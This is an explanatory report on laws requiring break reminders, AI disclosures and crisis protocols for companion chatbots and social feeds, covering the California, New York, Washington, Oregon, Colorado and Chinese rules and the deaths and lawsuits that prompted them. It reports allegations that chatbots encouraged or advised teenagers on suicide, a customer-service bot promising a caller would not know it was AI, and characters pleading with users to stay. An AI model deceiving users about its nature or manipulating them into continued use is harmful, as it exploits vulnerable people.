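# Laws requiring break reminders and crisis protocols for recommender systems and companion chatbots

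## Why lawmakers require services to interrupt their users

Break-reminder and crisis-protocol laws require digital services to interrupt long use, or to respond in a set way when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. They apply to two kinds of product. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what a user sees next, as in a video feed. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many sessions. California, New York and China prescribe these measures directly, while the European Union and the United Kingdom rely mainly on broad duties to reduce risk. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a Washington think tank critical of most such proposals, reports nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states as of August 2026.

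Supporters of these laws cite several deaths. They also argue that feeds and companion chatbots have no stopping point, and that the companies behind them have little commercial reason to add one.

### How a feed and a chatbot produce the next item

When a user opens a feed, the software gathers a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A statistical model trained on records of past behaviour then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this particular user is to watch it to the end, like it or comment on it. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results. In simplified form:

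score = w₁ × P(watches to the end) + w₂ × P(likes) + w₃ × P(comments) + …

The posts with the highest scores appear first. What the user does next becomes new data for the model, so later rankings fit that user more closely. Leigh Day, the law firm that acted for a bereaved family, says in *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) that Instagram introduced a ranking algorithm in 2016.

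A companion chatbot writes new text instead of retrieving existing material. It uses a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The operator, the person or company that makes the chatbot available, gives the model a description of the character to play, the conversation so far and often some notes saved from earlier sessions. The model generates a reply piece by piece until it produces a marker that ends its turn. The program then waits for the next message, which starts the same process with a longer transcript.

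A chatbot's memory and stable character make talking to it feel like a relationship. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can also serve as companions, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) notes that people turn to them for social and therapeutic support. The paper cites a 2025 estimate by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, that 52% of US teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

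Engagement optimisation means designing or training a system to increase time spent, return visits or replies. In a feed, this happens largely through the weights a company gives to different outcomes. If it gives watching time a high weight, the feed will be good at increasing watching time. In a chatbot, it can happen through training, if the developer rewards the model for longer conversations, or through features around the model such as push notifications. Knox and colleagues give the example of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, whose developers explicitly optimised it for engagement metrics. Companies have a commercial reason to do this because advertising income tends to rise with time spent, and a subscription business needs people to come back. Outsiders can't easily tell how hard any given company pushes for engagement, because companies seldom publish their weights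 or training signals in full.

### Why there is no stopping point

Books and broadcasts end, and a reader who wants more must make the small decision to find another book. Infinite scroll removes that decision by loading new posts before the user reaches the bottom of the screen, and autoplay removes it by starting the next video unless the user intervenes. With both features on, the user has to make an effort only to stop. A chatbot answers every message at any hour and may end its answer with a question.

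The scoring formula has no term for whether a user has had enough. Any ranking has a top item, however poor the candidates, and a language model can always generate another reply. The marker at the end of a chatbot's turn ends only that reply. This can go badly even when the system works as designed. A distressed teenager who watches a bleak video to the end produces the same signal as a contented one who finishes football highlights, and in both cases the software scores similar videos higher. Legislators who want the service to interrupt or end use at some point therefore have to require it.

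Knox and colleagues describe a related, longer-term problem, the "absence of natural endpoints for relationships". Human relationships end through death, distance or a change in priorities, but software can persist indefinitely. They suggest several causes besides the digital nature of the product, including the commercial incentive to keep users, design cycles too short to observe how relationships develop, and the lack of an accepted norm for how a relationship with an AI should end. Some users of Replika, a companion app, have reported guilt at the thought of deleting or neglecting their chatbot. Knox and colleagues present these causes as hypotheses for others to test, and they do not establish how much harm results from the missing endpoints.

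Services also have reason to be careful about how they end interactions, because an interruption can itself cause distress, particularly when the user has come to depend on whatever it interrupts. Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, died if their owners neglected them, which upset children. Some versions could instead grow up, find a partner and leave. Users have also mourned chatbots that companies withdrew or altered.

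ITIF disputes the larger premise. It accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective regulation, but it objects to what it calls the "online addiction" narrative and to applying social media rules to a very different technology. The technologies do differ in what operators can see. A feed's operator can infer distress only roughly, mostly from clicks and viewing times, while a chatbot's operator has the user's own words. That makes a timer a rather crude tool for chatbots, but it also makes a duty to respond to what users write more practical for chatbots than for feeds.

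### The deaths that prompted the laws

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow in north London, died on 21 November 2017. The inquest into her death concluded on 30 September 2022 that she had died from self-harm while depressed and suffering "the negative effects of on-line content". *Social media content contributed to teenager’s death* (Dyer, 2022) reported that no earlier inquest in Britain had held social media content partly responsible for a suicide.

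In his *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* of 13 October 2022, the senior coroner Andrew Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of it selected for Molly Russell without any request. He thought it likely that such material had affected her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". According to the campaign group Good Law Project, the inquest heard that 2,100 of the 16,300 Instagram posts she had saved, shared or liked in her last months concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Those figures count only posts she responded to, so they don't measure how many the algorithm had shown her. The law firm Leigh Day reported that Pinterest's head of community operations admitted the site had not been safe when she used it. Meta's head of health and wellbeing defended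 much of what she had seen on Instagram but conceded that two posts broke its rules.

A judicial officer made these findings after two weeks of evidence, though an inquest in England cannot decide civil or criminal liability. The findings are narrower than the later debate might suggest. Walker tied the harm of the binge periods to their content, finding that they were likely to have had a negative effect "if involving this content". His six concerns covered the mixing of adults and children, age checks, age-specific content, algorithms and advertising, parental access and linked accounts, but not the length of time she spent online. He recommended that the government consider legislation and an independent regulator, which supports a general duty to make feeds safer much more directly than it supports requiring break reminders. The Online Safety Bill was already before Parliament and became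 law in October 2023.

The American cases rest on allegations. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 (ABA Journal, *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*). In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbot he had been using. She alleged that Character.AI had used addictive design features to draw him in and that the chatbot had encouraged him in the moments before his death. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several similar suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability. The federal court in Florida dismissed the Setzer case after the agreement, and no court had decided whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

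Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on suicide, as Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*. They also allege that OpenAI had the technology to identify and stop dangerous conversations, and already used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

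OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 court answer, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). That count, if right, rebuts a charge that the chatbot never mentioned help, but not the charge that the conversations should have stopped. A law that requires only a referral would not require the chatbot to stop them either. The case remains unresolved. By 1 December 2026 it was one of 33 coordinated suits against the company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

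California's legislators acted well before any court ruled. Garcia testified for SB 243, the state's first companion-chatbot law. Its author, Senator Steve Padilla, wrote to every member of the legislature after learning of Raine's death. He argued on the Senate floor that the industry had an incentive "to capture young people’s attention and hold it" (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*). A second statute, SB 1119 of 2026, is called "Adam's Law".

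SB 243 nonetheless addresses that incentive only indirectly. One draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The enacted text omits both restrictions but keeps notices and a crisis protocol, which interrupt the product at certain moments without changing its objective. CalMatters reported that after the bill changed, a technology trade group that had opposed it began supporting it, while two child-safety groups, Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight, moved their support to a stricter bill.

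### The legal techniques

The laws use four main techniques, often in combination.

A prescribed notice is a message whose content and timing are set by law. It may be a break reminder, which suggests that the user pause but lets them continue, or an AI disclosure, which tells the user that they are talking to a machine. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires both at least every three hours when the operator knows that the user is a minor. The company can still make the product as absorbing as it likes between notices.

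A default time limit applies from the start, and only a permitted person, often a parent, can change it. Under the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), children in California will be limited by default to one hour per session and two hours per day with an operator's companion chatbots. With such a limit, the company still decides how to fill the permitted time and how to end each session.

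A prescribed crisis response requires the operator to keep a crisis protocol, a set procedure for detecting and responding to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol usually centers on a crisis referral, a message directing the user to a hotline, text line or emergency service. The operator generally still makes many of the difficult decisions, including how to detect these expressions, what threshold to set for acting and, unless the statute says otherwise, whether the conversation continues afterwards.

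The EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act impose a general duty to assess and reduce risk. Each law lists harms, and companies must look for them in their own services and act on what they find. The company first judges how serious a risk is and which remedy is proportionate, and a regulator can challenge that judgement.

An outsider with a stopwatch can check whether a service complies with a notice requirement or time limit, but a company can comply with either without changing the weights in its ranking formula. A general duty can cover those weights, but proving a breach requires access to internal records and an argument about what would have been reasonable. SB 1119 combines all four techniques and also restricts particular behaviour, such as a chatbot discouraging a child from taking breaks. The table lists the main laws in the order their duties begin.

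| Place and law | Date in force | Main technique |
|---|---|---|
| European Union: Digital Services Act | August 2023 for the first very large services; 17 February 2024 in full | General duty |
| China: Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace | 1 January 2024 | Time controls within a special mode for minors |
| United Kingdom: Online Safety Act, child-safety duties | 25 July 2025 | General duty |
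| New York: AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Prescribed notice; crisis response |
| California: SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Prescribed notice; crisis response |
| California: SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | 1 July 2027 for the main child-safety duties | Default time limit; crisis response; general duty; prescribed notice |

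## Which chatbots and which users the US state laws cover

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve US states with companion-chatbot laws as of 1 September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force on that date. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The count excludes at least eight laws, including those in Nevada, Utah and Illinois, that deal only with chatbots offering mental health care.

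All twelve laws require an AI disclosure and a crisis protocol, and all but New York's and Rhode Island's add duties towards minors. An operator's duties therefore depend first on whether its product meets the state's definition and then, in most states, on whether the law treats a particular user as a minor.

### The definition in SB 243

California's SB 243 covers AI systems that people use through ordinary language and that meet certain other conditions. One is that the system must give "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". Any chatbot built on a large language model does this, unlike a phone menu that plays recorded messages.

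The system must also be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The statute doesn't define social needs, but "capable" refers to what the product can do, whatever its maker intended, so a company can't avoid the law just by advertising its chatbot as a homework helper. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

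The statute's wording on relationships is less clear. It says a system can meet social needs "including by" showing anthropomorphic (human-seeming) features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. "Including" often introduces examples, so on a literal reading a chatbot that forgets everything between sessions might still qualify. Eichen and Leong, however, treat the ability to recall past interactions as necessary. The text doesn't settle which reading is right, which matters for an assistant whose user has switched off its memory.

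There are three exclusions: business and productivity tools, video game features, and stand-alone voice assistants.

A general assistant with memory probably falls within the law because it adapts to the user, remembers earlier conversations and can keep a lonely person company. Its operator might cite the exclusion for productivity, research and technical assistance, but that exclusion applies only if every use of the bot is on the statutory list. Many people use general assistants for emotional support, which is not on the list.

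A customer-service bot falls outside the law if it is used only for customer service. An airline's booking assistant clearly qualifies for this exclusion. A shop that puts an unrestricted language model on its website has a weaker claim to it, because the exclusion depends on how customers use the bot, and they can talk to it about anything.

The test for excluding a game character is stricter. The character's replies must relate to the game, and it must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation about anything else. A character with scripted lines passes easily, but one that runs on a language model may not, since a player might get it to discuss other topics despite the developer's instructions. A character that fails the test isn't automatically a companion chatbot. For example, a shopkeeper that doesn't remember returning players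 may not meet the basic definition.

A smart speaker is exempt if it is a stand-alone device that does not sustain a relationship with the user or produce replies likely to elicit emotional responses. A speaker that only sets timers and plays music meets this test, but a software update that added memory and open-ended conversation could bring it under the law.

Adam's Law, SB 1119, keeps this definition and its exclusions. The enacted text published by CalMatters (2026) adds exceptions for colleges that offer a chatbot only in educational settings and for employers that offer one only to their own personnel at work.

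### New York's narrower test and the broader wording elsewhere

New York's law, in Article 47 of the General Business Law, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering past sessions and preferences, asking emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because a system must do all three, an assistant that remembers its user but never asks unprompted emotional questions could fall outside the law. New York also exempts systems primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so a company's advertising matters more there than in California.

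Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader definitions. Tobey and colleagues describe these laws as covering any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video, with or without a relationship with the user. The law firm Seyfarth reads Colorado's law as aimed at general-purpose conversational AI offered to the public. Almost any general assistant meets such a definition, so the laws limit their coverage mainly through exemptions.

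Colorado's law has many exemptions, and some are vague. One covers services whose output relates to a "narrow and discrete topic". The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asked the state in July to clarify this exemption (FPF, 2026). In August the Colorado Department of Law proposed the *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), under which it would consider whether the output came from a bounded task, such as answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment. Menu-based and rule-based bots would also qualify, but only if they cannot produce sexually explicit output or hold a conversation about suicide or self-harm.

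Under the proposal, the department would also ask whether the chatbot is the primary or only component of a game when applying the video game exemption. That would make it hard for a company to claim the exemption by adding a score to a companion app and calling it a game.

Two further exemptions use the phrases "designed to simulate emotional companionship" and "designed to encourage emotionally dependent interaction", so companionship still matters in Colorado when deciding whether an exemption applies. The proposed signs of companionship include a name or avatar, personalised dialogue, memory of past conversations and a failure to address sycophancy (continual agreement and validation). Several of these signs also apply to popular general assistants.

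These details were not final in late October. The department issued a revised interim draft on 6 October and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the draft kept a start date of 1 January 2027. Crenshaw objected that businesses would see the final rules only shortly before then, and asked for at least twelve months to comply.

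### The dispute over company-drafted exemptions

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but all but Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots inside another service. Transformer noted that this could exempt several companies with popular chatbots, such as Meta and Google. Yet a conversation inside a larger app can be just as intimate as one in a separate companion app.

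Critics regarded the legislation as an industry template. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project said technology lobbyists routinely supply whole bills and then use proxy groups to make it look as if the bills have local support. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which wanted a different bill in Hawaii, warned that legislators would "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected.

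Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. The company did not respond to Transformer's questions about the exemptions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, told Transformer that he had not seen any model bill and that Google had simply been "consistent on what they want to see" as lawmakers worked through individual provisions.

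The similar wording and Google's interventions make some coordination likely, but they don't show who wrote the first draft. The dispute continued after the legislative sessions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR in September, reported that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. By then, all six states except Arizona had companion-chatbot laws.

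Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a federal law that would require disclaimers that chatbots are not sentient, ban gamified rewards and require a "pause-and-direct" response to questions about self-harm. This doesn't answer the criticism about embedded chatbots, because those duties wouldn't apply to exempt products.

Company involvement does not always lead to a narrow law. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots, then dropped it after advocacy groups criticised both its content and the use of a ballot. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the bill that became Adam's Law built on that measure's framework. Adam's Law has some of the most demanding age rules of any state.

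### How a user comes to count as a minor

The statutes differ in how much an operator must do to learn a user's age.

| Law | When the duties towards minors apply |
|---|---|
| California: SB 243 | The operator knows that the user is a minor |
| Most other states with such duties | The operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor |
| Georgia | The operator must also estimate age where this is proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit output |
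| Colorado | The operator must estimate users' ages using commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods |
| California: SB 1119 | The operator must determine each user's age or protect everyone as a child |

If a user mentions an eighth-grade science test and the operator has never asked for a birth date, the operator can argue under SB 243 that it doesn't "know" the user's age, because the statute doesn't say whether a remark in a chat log amounts to knowledge. That argument is much weaker under a "reason to know" standard, because a reasonable person would infer the user's age from the remark. Neither standard clearly requires the operator to look for such evidence.

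Some of the 2026 bills would require regulators to prove more. Hawaii's, as it stood in March, required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Arizona's applied only to minors with accounts, which would have excluded children who used a free chatbot without registering. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that such provisions were a "technical loophole".

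Colorado's duty to estimate age largely closes that gap. Under the August proposal, an operator could not rely solely on a user's stated age or on terms of service that exclude children. It would have to test how accurate its method is and reassess its estimate when new evidence appears. It could not treat a user as an adult on the basis of an inconclusive result.

The Colorado Department of Law also listed the factors it would consider in deciding whether an operator had wilfully disregarded clear evidence of a user's age. These include a user saying they are a minor, recurring talk of high-school situations, complaints from parents, and forms that automatically fill in an adult's birth date. An operator that ignored the remark about the science test would risk such a finding, particularly if similar remarks kept appearing.

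### California's age signal, in an app and in a browser

Instead of the "knows" test for minors, Adam's Law lets an operator choose between determining each user's age and applying the law's protections to everyone. An operator that determines ages and excludes children is exempt from most of the other duties but must publish a description of how its age checks work. The section on age sets no delayed start date, so it appears to apply from 1 January 2027, six months before most of the child-safety duties.

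For apps, the law relies on AB 1043, the California Legislature's *Digital Age Assurance Act*, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Eichen and Leong explain how the system will work:

1. When someone sets up an account on a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the user's age. For a child's device, the account holder is a parent or guardian.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
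3. When the user downloads and launches a chatbot app, the developer must request the bracket from the operating system or app store.
4. Once the developer receives this signal, the law treats it as having actual knowledge of the user's age range. A chatbot operator can then attach the bracket to the user's account and apply the child protections.

The last step removes the defence available under SB 243, because a developer can't claim not to know about a signal that the law required it to request. The signal can still identify a child as an adult if the child uses a parent's phone or a device set up with a false birth date. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* points out that AB 1043 does not require anyone to check the age entered at setup, whereas app-store laws in Utah and Texas require verification.

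When someone uses a chatbot through a browser, they don't download an app, so the operator may receive no signal. The operator then needs reasonable grounds for concluding that the user is an adult, a standard Adam's Law takes from California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. Eichen and Leong expect the state attorney general's regulations under the 2024 law to settle which grounds are good enough. The attorney general proposed them in May 2026 and was due to finalise them by the end of the year. The proposed regulations would accept facial age estimation, government identification and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor, but would reject self-declaration.

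A teenager could therefore go through different age checks for the same chatbot. In the app, the operator would rely on the age a parent entered during setup, but in the browser it might ask for a face scan.

Under AB 1043 as enacted, an operator that receives a user's age signal through an app is also treated as knowing that user's age when they reach the app in other ways. The version of a follow-up bill, AB 1856, summarised by CalMatters would treat the operator as knowing the user's age only when the user comes from a specified device. If a child used a chatbot on a phone and then on a school laptop, the operator could be treated as not knowing the child's age on the laptop.

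A spring draft of the bill would also have extended the signal to the web, with parallel requirements for browser providers and website operators, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By July the legislature had dropped the most contested parts of that expansion, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In late August the Assembly approved the Senate's amendments by 69 votes to 0, under a title that refers only to software applications (California Legislature, *California Assembly Bill 1856*, 2026).

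### Privacy and the incentive not to know

Bagchi objected to Hawaii's bill on privacy grounds, saying that companies can't confirm someone's age without intruding on their privacy. His trade group, the Chamber of Progress, argued that even the bill's cautious wording could push companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users' behavior. The privacy objection is somewhat persuasive for chatbots in particular, because people tell them things they would not want linked to an identity document. Adults would lose privacy too, since an operator can't identify children without checking everyone.

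Supporters of age assurance answer that if a company's duties depend on knowing that a user is a child, the company has a reason not to find out. Under SB 243, a company that asks every user's age takes on extra duties towards each child it identifies, while a competitor that never asks may have only the duties it has towards all users. The California Legislature's analysis of AB 1043 makes the related argument that the lack of a standard and private way to establish age had hindered enforcement of the state's existing child-safety laws.

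A "reason to know" standard only partly removes companies' incentive to avoid learning users' ages, because a company can reduce what it has reason to know by keeping fewer records or by not analysing the ones it has. A duty to estimate age removes that advantage, but how much privacy users lose depends on the estimation method.

California's device signal gives the operator only an age bracket, so it is easy to get wrong. EFF opposes even this system and considers AB 1043 unconstitutional. Colorado's proposal would limit what operators collect for age checks, call for prompt deletion and forbid them from making government identification the only option. It would also have them reassess users' ages using behaviour and "contextual information derived through conversations". That would probably catch more children who had entered a false age, but operators would have to keep checking what all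 their users write for signs of youth.

The second option in Adam's Law, protecting everyone as a child, does not fully avoid the problem. The operator need not ask anyone's age, but the default settings, including the time limits, must stay in place until the operator has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. An adult who wanted to talk for longer than an hour would therefore still have to show their age.

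## Break reminders in law

Some states require operators to interrupt long conversations with a notice if they know that a user is a minor or have to treat the user as one. California's requirement is a single sentence in SB 243 that leaves operators a good deal of choice. Similar clauses elsewhere differ in how often the notice appears, who sees it and whether it mentions a break.

### SB 243's three-hour notice

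Section 22602(c)(2) of the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the enacted text of SB 243, requires break reminders for users the operator knows are minors. During continuing interactions with a companion chatbot, the operator must "provide by default a clear and conspicuous notification" at least every three hours. The notification must remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. The clause applies until Adam's Law replaces it.

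This clause doesn't require reminders for adults or for teenagers whose age the operator doesn't know. Those users are entitled only to the general AI disclosure, which the operator must give when a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. That disclosure has no set schedule, and an app that clearly labels its characters as AI may never have to show it.

Operators must send reminders at least every three hours. The statute doesn't specify their wording, size or duration. It also doesn't specify whether the notice must come from the app, as a banner or pop-up, or can be a line of dialogue from the character. A hint within a role-play would probably fail the "clear and conspicuous" requirement, because the user might take it as part of the story.

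The words "by default" suggest that the reminder is on from the start and that someone can turn it off. The neighbouring duties, to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to take measures against sexually explicit material, don't contain those words, which supports this reading. But the clause doesn't identify who may change the setting. If the minor may, then a minor who finds the reminder annoying can turn it off. "By default" could also mean only that the user need not ask for the reminder, in which case the operator could not offer an off switch.

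If the user ignores the notice, the operator does not have to pause the conversation, ask for an acknowledgement or tell a parent. The next reminder is due within three hours.

Many users will not talk for long enough to see a reminder. *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put average use of Character.AI at around two hours a day. The figure isn't specific to minors, and the average may include some very heavy users, who are presumably the ones the legislature had in mind. Still, a teenager with average habits would not reach the three-hour mark in a day, and one who started at 10 p.m. and kept going would not see the first reminder until 1 a.m.

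### How an AI disclosure became a break reminder

The notice did not originally include a message about breaks. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), dated 28 March 2025, required operators to notify every user at the start of any interaction, and at least every three hours after that, that the chatbot was not human. The bill as amended on 3 July still contained this requirement.

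That version was mainly a response to deception. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a customer-service bot from Bland AI that, in a mock call from a dermatology office, promised that the patient would not know she was talking to an AI. The committee argued that chatbots built for engagement tend to become whatever keeps the user engaged, and that existing guardrails often fail to stop them from misrepresenting themselves. A repeated disclosure addresses that concern in conversations of any length.

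By the time the governor approved the bill on 13 October, the legislature had split the notice in two. Adults kept only the disclosure required when a reasonable person would be misled. Known minors got the notice every three hours, which now included a reminder to take a break. The final text therefore addresses long use more directly than the drafts did, but for far fewer people. The timed notice also now depends on what the operator knows about a user's age, which did not matter when everyone received it.

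### When the three hours begin and end

SB 243 doesn't define "continuing". *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), by Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that it is unclear what counts as continuous use or how long a pause must be to reset the reminder timer.

Suppose a 15-year-old, whose age the operator knows, starts chatting at 4 p.m. and stops at 6:50 p.m. After a 15-minute pause for dinner, the teenager chats from 7:05 until 9:55 p.m. That makes two stretches of 2 hours 50 minutes, or 5 hours 40 minutes in total. The number of reminders depends on how the operator reads the clause:

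- If "continuing interactions" means one unbroken session, neither stretch reaches three hours and the teenager gets no reminder.
- If the operator adds up the time spent chatting, the total reaches three hours at 7:15 p.m. and the teenager gets one reminder. A second would be due at six hours, which the teenager doesn't reach.
- If the operator treats the whole evening as one interaction and lets the clock run through dinner, three hours pass at 7 p.m. The teenager gets one reminder on returning, and the next would be due at 10 p.m., five minutes after the conversation ends.

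The statute doesn't settle which reading is right. One argument for the unbroken session is that AB 56, a law on social media warnings that the governor approved on the same day, counts "cumulative active use", so the legislature had a phrase for total time and did not use it in SB 243. But SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot refers to a relationship "across multiple interactions", which treats each interaction as a separate episode. The plural "continuing interactions" could then mean a run of episodes with short gaps between them. The purpose of the clause also favours that reading, since a short break for dinner hardly removes the need for a reminder after nearly three hours of chatting.

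Counting total time also has a problem, because SB 243 sets no period over which to count. If the count never reset, a teenager who chatted for half an hour a day would get a reminder every sixth day, after only half an hour in the app that day. A sensible version of this reading needs a daily reset, which the text doesn't contain.

The uncertainty matters more for a chatbot than for a video. A video is either playing or not, but a chat consists of messages with gaps between them, and the operator's records may show only when each message arrived. The operator has to decide how long a gap can be before the session ends. A ten-minute limit would make the dinner in the example reset the clock, but a thirty-minute limit wouldn't. An operator that wants fewer interruptions could choose two minutes and rarely send a reminder. One that wants to avoid the dispute can add up each day's use and also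 remind anyone whose unbroken session reaches three hours, because the clause doesn't forbid sending more reminders than it requires.

### New York, Washington and Oregon

New York also uses a three-hour interval, but its notice goes to adults and children alike and tells them they are not communicating with a human. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (New York Legislature, 2025) requires operators to give this notice, verbally or in writing, at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours "for continuing AI companion interactions". Operators must give it whether or not anyone would be misled, and they don't need to know a user's age to comply.

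New York's notice is an AI disclosure repeated at set intervals. It may break a user's concentration, but it includes no suggestion to stop. The word "continuing" creates the same problem as in California. In the dinner example, the teenager would see a notice at 4 p.m. and then either one more or none, depending on how that word is read.

The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours for all users. The interval falls to one hour if the operator knows the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. Neither the three-hour notice nor the hourly one has to mention a break. Gluck suggests that some operators may find it easier to send the hourly notice to everyone than to sort users by age.

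With a shorter interval, it also matters less whether a pause starts a new interaction. Under Washington's law, the teenager in the example would get six notices if it did, three in each stretch (at the beginning, after one hour and after two hours). The teenager would also get six if the time spent chatting were added up, one at the start and one after each of the five full hours. An earlier draft in the Washington Legislature's *SHB 2225* also listed "a new session" as a separate trigger. The final text omits it, so it is somewhat unclear whether someone who returns after a short pause is beginning a new interaction.

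Oregon's law, which takes effect on the same day as Washington's, is closest to California's. Under the Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), an operator must remind a minor to take a break, and that the output is artificially generated, at least every three hours "of interaction". Without the word "continuing", the phrase reads more naturally as total time spent chatting, which would give the teenager one reminder. The duty also covers more children, because it applies when the operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546*, as introduced, set the interval at one hour, and legislators later lengthened it to three.

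Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent statements designed to discourage minors from taking breaks. Oregon requires similar measures against messages that simulate loneliness or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation. California's SB 243 has no such rule, so a California operator could show the required notice and then let the character beg the user to stay when the user says "I should go." That reply may well influence a user who is already attached to the character more than the notice does.

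The remaining state laws also vary in timing. Tobey and colleagues found that some require disclosure only at the start, while others call for repeated or persistent notices during long conversations.

### China's two-hour reminder

China requires break reminders at shorter intervals than California, and for a wider range of users. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The rules cover services that simulate a person's character and style of communication to offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that involve no such interaction.

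Article 18 requires the provider to remind users to pay attention to how long they have spent after every two hours of continuous use. The reminder may come in the dialogue or in a pop-up, so China explicitly allows the chatbot itself to deliver it. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, presents the reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of excessive dependence. The full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) supports a broader reading. In that translation, signs of dependence trigger a different notice, which tells users that the content comes from AI. The two-hour reminder is in a separate sentence without that condition. Just Security, a law and policy journal, likewise describes the two-hour reminder as applying regardless of age.

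The final wording is milder than the draft. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that the draft would have services ask users to take a break after two hours. The final text requires only a reminder about time, so a message such as "You have been chatting for two hours" would presumably be enough.

As with the American laws, it is unclear whether a pause restarts the clock for "continuous use", but the shorter interval again makes this less important. The teenager in the example would get two reminders whether the provider restarted the clock after dinner or added up the time. But if pauses restart the clock, a user who took a break every 110 minutes could still avoid the reminder.

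Article 19 requires the provider to offer an easy way to exit and to stop the service promptly when the user asks to leave, including by voice or by typing a keyword. The provider must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. For minors, the rules require, in addition to reminders, a special mode with optional time limits.

### Warnings on social media feeds

Laws on social media feeds define the timing of their reminders more precisely than most of the chatbot laws do, but their messages are mostly about health. The most detailed is AB 56, the California Legislature's *Social media* (2025), which becomes operative on 1 January 2027. It applies to services with personalised feeds of the kind covered by California's 2024 law on addictive feeds, and it requires warnings in two sizes.

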